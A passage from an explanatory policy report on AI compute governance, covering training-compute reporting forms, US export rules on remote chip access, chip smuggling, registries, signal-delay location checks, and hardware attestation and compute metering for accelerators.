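| Duration | 1 March to 29 May; 90 days; 216 million chip-hours | Yes, but rounded | Exact hours allow a comparison with invoices. |
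| Utilisation | 40% of peak, averaged over all 90 days including pauses | No | The hardware method depends on it, and the period must match the hours. |
| Total for the run | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP by hardware; 3.0 × 10^26 by architecture | One total for the model | A large gap between the two shows where to ask questions. |
| Cumulative total for the model | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, itemised by activity | Total without a breakdown | A regulator can apply its own rules on which activities count. |
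| Method and error | Both formulas, with their assumptions; error of 15% either way | Method only | The range shows whether the true value could lie across a threshold. |
| Data volume and model size | 50 trillion tokens processed, including repeats; 1 trillion active parameters | Dataset size and total parameters | The architecture method needs these versions of the figures. |
| Energy | 220,000 megawatt-hours, metered for the whole building | Yes | It gives a rough check on the chip-hours. |
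| Site | Data centre, country and operator | No | An inspector needs to know where to go and who else holds records. |
| Changes since the last report | Run extended from 80 to 90 days | Date and version number only | It explains why the total differs from the forecast. |
| Records kept | Job logs, invoices and meter readings, with place and length of storage | No | Nobody can check the other fields later without them. |

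Developers could use the same form for a forecast before the run, an update if the plans change substantially, and a final report. The forecast would contain the fields that the EU notification requires, plus the planned hardware and site. The final report would replace the estimates with measurements.

Developers already have most of the figures. They need the number of chips, the hours and the amount of data to budget for the run, and their engineers monitor utilisation because wasted chip time is expensive. A company that rents its chips will find energy and site the hardest fields to fill in, since the data-centre operator holds that information, so rental contracts should require the operator to provide it. Itemising the total is also laborious for a project with many small experiments, which is a reason to require the full form only near or above a threshold.

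California requires developers to keep the unredacted version of a published document for five years. Under the EU's code of practice, companies keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. Neither rule necessarily preserves the logs behind the compute figure, so the form needs its own retention period.

### Logs for 100,000 chips

The chip-hours in the example could come from a separate log for every chip or from records of whole jobs. Per-chip logs would be very large, though they seem more thorough. One reading per second from each of 100,000 chips would produce almost 780 billion readings over 90 days, or about 78 terabytes at 100 bytes per reading. A developer could store that much, but a regulator would have to add it all up again to get a single total.

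The software that assigns work to the chips already keeps a much shorter record, listing each job's chip type, number of chips, and start and end times. The number of entries depends mainly on how often the job stops. Training for Llama 3.1 405B was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about 53 times a day. After 90 days, its log would have fewer than 5,000 entries, which an auditor could read in a spreadsheet.

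Broken and replaced chips also cause fewer problems with aggregated logs than with per-chip readings. To turn per-chip readings into a total for one model, an auditor would need to know which job each chip was running at every moment. Each entry in a job log already includes the number of chips. Per-chip readings are also more sensitive, because the pattern of activity across the cluster could reveal how the developer divides the model among its chips.

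Per-chip readings would not necessarily be more trustworthy either. Ansari notes that the H100's designers meant its operation counters for debugging, not for resisting manipulation. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing and other business purposes. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use, but notes that each provider sees only its own customers. This monitoring also misses developers that own their data centres.

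Aggregation makes it easier to mislabel work, such as by recording part of a training run as inference. The log should therefore cover every job in the cluster during the reporting period, so that the hours for all jobs, plus idle time and repairs, add up to the cluster's capacity. Developers could also keep per-chip readings for a small random sample and include in the report a cryptographic hash of the full records, which is a short code computed from the records that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later use the hash to confirm that the records are the originals, so the developer wouldn't have to hand them over at the start.

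### Keeping the reports confidential

The complete form collects more commercially valuable information in one place than any current law requires. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, and the *Model Documentation Form* limits their requests to items strictly necessary for their task. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why.

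A regulator deciding which fields to keep secret has to consider them together, because a reader can calculate some figures from others. If the regulator published the example's total of 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and its 50 trillion tokens, a competitor could divide the total by six times the number of tokens and learn that the model has a trillion active parameters. Publishing only the total would not reveal this. A broad range, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP", would reveal even less and still show the public which rules apply.

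The data centre's exact location deserves more protection than the total, because it could help someone attack the site or steal the model's weights. The regulator needs the address, but other authorities and the public usually need only the country.

Developers also need to be able to correct their reports. A company that discovers it undercounted its compute has a reason to say nothing if the correction would be the main evidence for fining it. Australia restricts how authorities can use some information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents, and Piper Alderman reports that a parliamentary committee wants to expand these "limited use protections" for frontier AI companies. A similar rule for compute reports could protect prompt corrections of honest mistakes while still letting regulators punish deliberate undercounting that they discover by other means.

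## How are chips tracked after they are sold?

A developer's report on a training run covers only the chips that the developer says it used. Governments also try to track chips directly, so far mainly to enforce US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The lower end of the range has the best support, because indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing chips. The rest of the range depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

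Most of these chips start out as legal exports. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports them, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found purchases through universities.

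*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes between a chip's location, its users and their purpose. A company in Shenzhen can use a chip full-time while it stays at its registered address in Malaysia, so an authority that knows only the location may miss the more important facts of who is using the chip and why.

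### The November 2026 rule on remote access

By the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS, the US export-control agency, responded with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies immediately, but the agency still accepts comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

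Under the main provision, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore restricted.

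BIS calculates the aggregate figure by adding up the TPP of all the chips that restricted companies can use at one data centre or across linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore, each site provides 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, their combined 12.7 million exceeds the limit.

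It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Katten, a law firm, describes the limit as applying to access for "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that "companies" receive. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, both are below the limit under the first reading, but the data centre is above it under the second.

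The rule can also apply to chips that an operator installed years ago. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer within the country, even if nobody moves the hardware, and the operator then needs the licence. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The only exemption based on purpose covers chips used solely to run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Nobody can confirm this use from the chips' location or the customer's identity, because the same chips could also train a language model.

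### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 are needed to exceed the limit. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they perform 758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^17, FLOP/s. They would need 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, or about 193 days in 8-bit arithmetic. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years at 16 bits.

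The table combines The National Law Review's figures for several chips with the same calculation.

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit | Days to 10^25 FLOP (16-bit, 40% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 386 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 386 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 385 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 577 |

The B300 differs because its TPP is calculated from its 4-bit speed. At 16 bits it is no faster than the B200, so a customer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic gets a third less computation within the same limit. The limit allows almost the same amount of computation with any of the other three chips.

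A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of the largest developers. The revoked Executive Order 14110 required reports only on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, about 133 times the 16-bit speed of 758 H100s. But a restricted company could still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours for its V3 model, which would take 758 H800s about five months. The rule therefore slows a run of that size but doesn't prevent it, and it makes runs ten or a hundred times larger impractical.

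The limit also applies to computing speed, not total computation. A supplier needs a licence to rent a company 800 H100s for a week, which would use only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but not to rent it 750 for two years, which could use 1.9 × 10^25. BIS could have set the limit in FLOP instead, but exporters would then have to predict how long each customer would stay, which is harder to know at the time of sale than the number of chips.

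### Customer checks and monthly reports

The rule depends on what the exporter knows, so BIS also specifies what the exporter has to find out. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable. To show that it had no such knowledge, an exporter should find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

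Even these two layers of checks may not be enough. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is not restricted but trains models for, or supplies them to, a restricted company. A chip supplier would then have to know about the clients of the data centre's customers. Cloud companies don't normally ask who will use a model that a customer trains, and the customer may not have decided yet.

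Even if a sale needs no licence, the supplier must notify the buyer that the buyer will need one to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This notice is useful because a data centre's customers change much more often than its chips.

BIS judged that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present a higher risk of diversion. Advanced chips sent to or within these countries now need a licence whatever their use. Holland & Knight also reports a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between preapproved companies.

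Recipients in the five countries don't need the licence if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States, but the supplier then has to report to BIS every month. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of the report:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
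- the export classification, product name and stock-keeping code
- the TPP, the quantity and the date.

The list doesn't include serial numbers. BIS could learn from it that an American company's data centre in Johor received 1,000 H200s in December, but an inspector who counted 1,000 H200s there a year later couldn't tell whether they were the same chips.

The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them, so it does not apply when a restricted company rents computing power from an American data centre. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have closed part of this gap. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting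 requirement was based on Executive Order 14110, and the department had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked the order.

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires the recipient in China to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones (Federal Register, 2026). The requirement now affects few new chips, since Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200 to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

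### The AI Diffusion Rule and the dispute over authority

The new rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences almost worldwide and divided countries into three groups. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that 18 allies could receive unlimited quantities, while applications for China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could receive up to twice that by making security commitments to the United States. A single customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

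BIS would have had to keep a running total of every shipment to a country to apply a national allocation. The 2026 rule avoids this because it applies to each data centre, or linked group, separately. But nobody has to add up what a restricted company rents from unconnected operators, so its total could be well above 12 million TPP. This gap matters less for training, which needs fast links between chips, than for inference, which a company can divide among many sites.

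Lawyers question whether BIS can regulate remote access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports of goods, software and technology. A company that rents out computing power sends the customer none of these, so BIS used to advise that the service was not subject to its regulations. The law firm WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the extra powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

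BIS's best answer is that the rule controls the hardware. Exporters have long needed licences for certain uses of a product, and the rule adds another prohibited use. This argument works well for new shipments but is harder to defend for chips that a foreign company already owns, where the "transfer" is only the acceptance of a new customer.

BIS also claims that part of the restriction has existed since 2023. An older provision requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country, and BIS now reads this as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company stays under the new limit, at 9.5 million TPP, but fails the older test. One with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to a Chinese company exceeds the new limit but passes the older test. BIS wants companies that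 broke its reading of the older provision to report themselves, although many of them had relied on its previous advice. The National Law Review is sarcastic about the claim that part of the restriction dates from 2023, and the claim does seem the weakest part of the rule.

Nvidia now supports legislation that would explicitly authorize the remote-access rules, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The legislation would settle whether the rules are authorized in future cases, but not necessarily for companies that BIS accuses of breaking them before Congress acts.

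### Serial numbers and registries

A chip registry would record each chip individually. Sastry and colleagues propose an international one, to which chip makers and sellers would report every transfer. Each entry would need at least the chip's serial number, exact model, owner, installation site, date of last transfer and status, such as "in use", "in storage", "under repair" or "destroyed". Without the status field, the registry would fill with chips that no longer exist, and smuggled chips would be hard to distinguish from discarded ones.

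Serial numbers greatly reduce the work of an inspection because the inspector can check a random sample of chips. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 chips registered to a data centre are missing. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random from the registry and asks to see those chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or just under 5 per cent. If only 100 chips were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Counting every chip would take longer, and the operator could pass the count by borrowing chips from another site.

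A number printed on the case is easy to remove or copy, and smugglers already relabel chips. A registry would be more reliable if each chip could prove its identity with a cryptographic key.

Countries that import chips can collect some of this information too. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Collecting both is sensible because one figure helps to check the other. A data centre that imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 10 megawatts when busy. If it never draws more than 6 megawatts, some of the chips may be idle or somewhere else, though the power figure can't show which.

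Malaysia could also compare its figures with the monthly reports that American suppliers send to BIS, provided that both governments count the same things. For example, an importer might declare 1,250 servers while the supplier reports 10,000 GPUs. An official would need to know that each server holds eight GPUs to see that these are the same shipment. A common product code and a rule to count individual chips would prevent this confusion.

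### Measuring location by signal delay

Inspectors can't visit every data centre often, so researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. Shao (2026), in *Chip Wall*, divides these methods into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based ones. In asset-reported methods, the device reports its own position, for example from satellite signals, but reception is poor inside a data centre and the building's owner could feed the receiver false signals. Topology-based methods infer the location from the device's place in the network, which the owner can also disguise. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers delay-based methods the most promising because they depend on the speed of light.

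In a delay-based check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, and have to go there and back. The greatest possible distance is therefore:

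distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km from the server. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the server, the cable is 600 km long, and the equipment and the signature take one millisecond. The signal takes six milliseconds to travel through the cable and back, so the whole exchange takes seven milliseconds and the calculated limit is 700 km.

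A dishonest owner can delay the chip's answer but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but never that it is far away. A regulator therefore has to establish whether the chip is close enough to an approved place to rule out the forbidden ones. For example, Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. It could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia, which may or may not matter for the licence.

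Near a border, the method needs a server much closer to the chip. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within 1.4 milliseconds. If processing takes one millisecond, as in the example above, the server can be at most 40 km of cable away from the chip.

The method works in commercial settings, but most of the evidence comes from cases where the chips' operator wants it to work. Dorsey, a former analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, mentions demonstrations on H100s in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Google reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). But Google controls the chips, the network and the buildings, whereas a smuggler would control all of these except the chip and would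 have months to look for a weakness.

### What a location standard must fix

Companies could mean very different things when they claim to verify location by signal delay, so a standard would first have to specify who runs the **reference servers**, how many there are, and how far they may be from the chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a chip sending signals to a dozen or more servers in different places. The delay in each server's reply limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Having more servers also helps when one fails or an attacker gains control of it.

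Standards need a common formula for the error in a chip's estimated location. The figure of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time is right for ordinary fibre, but signals sent by radio or through some newer fibres travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives about 150 km per millisecond. A cautious standard would use the higher figure. The chip in the Singapore example would then be within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out China.

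The standard should also require several measurements and use the fastest. Congestion can only add delay, so the fastest response is the most informative. If half of all messages arrive late because of traffic, and the delays are independent, the chance that 20 in a row are late is about one in a million. Repeating the measurement matters because even a low error rate produces many false alarms at scale. If a regulator checks a million chips every week and 0.1 per cent fail for innocent reasons, it gets 1,000 false alarms a week. BIS has few investigators, and they would soon stop looking at the alarms.

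The **frequency** of checks determines how long a missing chip can go unnoticed. A shipment can cross Southeast Asia in days, so with annual checks investigators would learn that a chip had gone but have little chance of following it. Weekly checks seem frequent enough if two failures in a row trigger an inquiry, because the regulator would know within about two weeks. Checking more often adds work for little gain, because somebody has to deal with the failures even though the signals take almost no time.

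The hardest choice is how to treat chips that don't respond. A chip may fail to respond because it is broken, in a warehouse, in a cluster kept off the internet for security, or smuggled, and each case looks the same from the server. If 3 per cent of a 10,000-chip cluster is out of service on any given day, 300 chips don't respond for ordinary reasons, and the theft of 100 more would barely change the number that do. The regulator should therefore record how long each chip has gone without responding. Most repaired chips return to service within weeks, and an owner can show an inspector the ones in storage.

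BIS's remote-access rule already creates a presumption against the exporter when a data centre does not answer. A similar presumption for chips would be too harsh after one missed check but reasonable after, say, 60 days without an explanation. Sites that are permanently offline would need physical inspections, and the serial-number sampling described above would keep the inspections manageable.

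Even a good standard would leave gaps. Signal checks can show that a chip has stopped responding, but they can't find one that smugglers keep in storage or run on an isolated network. They locate the key that signs the response, which gives the chip's location only if nobody can extract the key. They also don't show who is using a chip remotely or what it is doing, so a Malaysian data centre that rented all its H100s to a Chinese company would pass every check.

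### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Congress is close to requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

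The bill would let companies choose between inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest. Sworn statements are much weaker than the other two, since a company that resells chips illegally will presumably also sign a false statement.

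The bill's effect therefore depends largely on the details that the Commerce Department adds. The bill would require the department to issue standards for chip security mechanisms, according to *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks. The law will change little if those standards accept a yearly sworn statement, but they could become the first official standard for locating AI chips if they specify which servers to use, how much error to allow, how often to check, and how to treat chips that don't respond.

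The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, along with two others that The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final defence package. Eastland reports that his was the last lawmaker's approval the bills needed, and that they had changed little in the negotiations. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as they have done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

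### Nvidia's position and the critics' case

Nvidia opposed compulsory tracking for most of this period, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which it belongs, still opposed it in March 2026. SIA (2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

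Nvidia's own products support Foster. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a large trial, but Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is equivalent to more than six times that many H100s. Smugglers are also unlikely to be among the first to install the software.

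Feasibility is therefore no longer a strong objection to a basic check, but it still is for a check that has to withstand a well-funded attacker. A law could easily require only the basic check while its supporters expect the more secure one.

Critics also argue that tracking will make foreign buyers distrust American chips. China has encouraged this distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20 chip, and CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, warned that hardware designed to monitor users or shut down remotely could expose sensitive systems to espionage. CGTN suggested that the United States could enforce its controls by putting trackers in shipments instead, but these would help only until someone unpacked the chips. CGTN has an interest in the outcome, but buyers in friendly countries may share its concern about depending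 on a foreign government's goodwill.

Supporters reply that the bill excludes the most dangerous features. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. A signal check needs to reveal only the chip's identity and response time, not the owner's data. However, the clause doesn't prohibit manufacturers from adding a kill switch voluntarily, and any new software that answers outside messages could contain a security flaw. An open specification that buyers can test would reassure them more than the clause does.

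Nvidia has also disputed that diversion is a serious problem. In October 2026 it called the known diversion of its products insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. But even Epoch AI's lower estimate, which rests mostly on documented cases, equals about a quarter of the computing power that China got legally or made itself, which is hard to call insignificant.

Buyers have better reason to worry about what Congress might do next. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. The law would let the United States refuse or withdraw permission to operate chips that foreign companies had already bought. That is close to what supporters of the present bill say it does not require.

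## What must a chip contain for its reports to be trusted?

A location check works only if the chip signs its answers with a key that nobody can copy. A report on how much computation the chip has done needs the same kind of key, plus a count of operations that the owner can't alter. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators already have such a key and most of the supporting technology, but the protected count has only been proposed.

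### From a fused key to a verified signature

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or state. It depends on the root of trust, the protected part of the chip that holds the keys.

At the factory, the manufacturer burns a unique secret key into fuses that nobody can reset. The H100 has such a key, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so outsiders can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

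When the chip starts up, it measures its software, meaning it computes a cryptographic hash of each piece before running it. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, specifies a way to do this called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Under DICE, the chip combines its secret with the hash of the first piece of software to produce the secret for the next stage, and each stage repeats the procedure. If someone changes the software at any stage, all the later secrets and the keys derived from them change, so altered firmware can't produce the signatures of the approved version.

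Measured start-up is different from secure boot, in which the chip won't run firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. The H100 uses secure boot to check for Nvidia's signature. But an old version of the firmware with a known flaw also has a valid signature, and only the measurement would show that the chip is running it.

The chip then has to send out its measurements. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the standards body DMTF, defines the messages one component uses to request another's certificates and signed measurements. As in a location check, the request includes a fresh random number. SPDM can also set up an encrypted connection, and the H100 uses SPDM to agree on keys with the software that controls the chip.

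Finally, someone has to check the result. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) attestation architecture separates the device that produces the evidence, the verifier that compares it with reference values, and the party that relies on the verdict. For a compute report, these could be a GPU, an accredited laboratory and a regulator. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI confidentially, describes the check for Nvidia's chips. The GPU creates an attestation key at start-up and signs its public half with the identity key from the factory. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia, checks with one Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and downloads the expected measurements for the GPU's firmware and driver versions from another.

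A foreign regulator may not want to depend on one American company at every step. Nvidia's design is also hard to inspect. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, talks and intercepted messages, and found that Nvidia's own sources are inconsistent about which of two processors performs the attestation. The Open Compute Project's Caliptra addresses part of this problem. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it to produce an open-source root of trust, including the circuit design and firmware, that any manufacturer can build into a chip. It uses DICE to derive its keys. Outsiders can study the design, but they still have to trust the factory to build it correctly.

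Consumer graphics cards lack this kind of attestation, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

### The missing statement of work

DICE, SPDM, the IETF architecture and Caliptra can together identify a chip and the software it started with. None of them defines a signed statement of how much work the chip has done. The IETF's format for attestation evidence comes closest, with standard fields for how long a device has been running and how often it has restarted. Running time alone is a poor measure of work, because an H100 that has been on for 90 days could have performed anything from almost nothing to 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP at its 16-bit peak.

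Adding a field would be easy because the format allows extensions, but it is harder to agree on what the field means and make sure the number in it is right. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call the general idea compute accounting, in which a protected meter measures the chip's activity and the chip signs the reading with its private key.

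A useful statement would have to identify the chip and its firmware, give the start and end of the period it covers, and count restarts so that gaps are visible. It should also count operations separately for each precision, so that a regulator could apply either the European Commission's rule or the US weighting by bit length.

### Turning performance counters into a meter

Accelerators already count much of what they do. According to Ansari, the H100's performance counters track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over the links and power consumption, among other things. Since these counters are for debugging, users can reset them, which a compute meter must not allow.

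The counters are also harder to reach in Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which offers the best protection by encrypting data so that the machine's operator can't read it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the usual tools for tracing a GPU's calculations shut off in this mode, because detailed timings could leak protected data. A meter would therefore need its own path from the counters to the root of trust. It should release only coarse totals, perhaps one per day, which reveal much less than a trace.

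The count also has to survive a loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a monotonic counter, which can only increase and keeps its value when the chip is off. Flash memory can store the value but wears out with repeated writes. Saving the count every second for five years would take about 158 million writes, far more than flash can withstand. Saving it every hour avoids this, but an owner could then remove up to an hour's work from the count by cutting the power.

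One solution is a small capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. Another is to add an hour's work at peak speed to the total after every restart. For a chip that restarts daily and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, the addition would overstate the total by up to about 10 per cent, so the capacitor seems worth its cost.

Counting clock cycles would be simpler than counting operations and, according to a proposal that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, harder to tamper with. But a cycle count measures time, not utilisation, so it gives only an upper bound on the operations a chip performed. That is enough to prove that a run stayed below a limit, but not to report the run's size. Even an exact count of operations would include recomputed activations, so the signed total would often be higher than the total as legally defined.

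Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. The cheapest adapts the existing counters, but firmware can access them, so this is the weakest option against a dishonest owner. The second spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that blocks so small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. The third seals the accelerator and a separate "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules and enclosures for international agreements. That division makes sense because a domestic regulator can also demand invoices and question staff.

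### Adding up the work of many chips

A meter on each chip doesn't give the total for a model, because someone still has to establish which chips were used for it. Relying on the developer for that would bring back the problem the meters were supposed to solve.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a log that travels with the data. A trusted component called an interlock sits on the only path into and out of each accelerator. At the start of a job, the operator switches the accelerator off and on to erase old data, and the interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another accelerator, the interlock attaches a list of every source that could have influenced the data and the number of operations each had performed. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own list and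 keeps the higher count for sources already on it.

Suppose that chips A and B exchange data, with their work in arbitrary units.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both chips work alone | A: 5 | B: 3 |
| A sends data to B | A: 5 | A: 5, B: 3 |
| A does two more units | A: 7 | A: 5, B: 3 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 7, B: 3 | A: 5, B: 3 |

A's total is now 10, which is correct. If each chip had kept only a running total, B would have sent 8, A would have added it to its own 7, and the resulting 15 would have counted A's first five units twice. B's total stays at 8, which is also correct because A's later work has not affected anything at B.

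A developer could hide earlier work in data brought in from outside the cluster, for example by loading a half-trained model and describing it as training data. The interlock therefore records the amount of outside data and its hash. An auditor who has inspected the same data, perhaps by tracing a random sample to its human authors, can later certify that hash. Small amounts could enter without an explanation, as long as the log keeps a running total.

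Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay as an alternative to an audit. The system would accept outside data only if someone could prove that it had existed for, say, three months, for instance by a hash in a public record. If the hardware stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need ten runs with nine waits between them to reach 10^27, which would take at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) The delay would also affect honest developers who want to train on recent data, so an audit seems better for most material.

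The log is small. Each accelerator needs 16 bytes for its session number and 12 for its count, so a million accelerators take up about 30 megabytes (MB). The count gets 12 bytes because the more usual eight would overflow in about five hours on an H100 running at its 16-bit peak. Keeping a record of every calculation would take far more space. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of such records per second if each started ten calculations a second. The true rate may be much higher, since Asad and Grunseid's test program, which imitates text generation, starts 181 calculations every 2.5 milliseconds, or about 72,000 a second.

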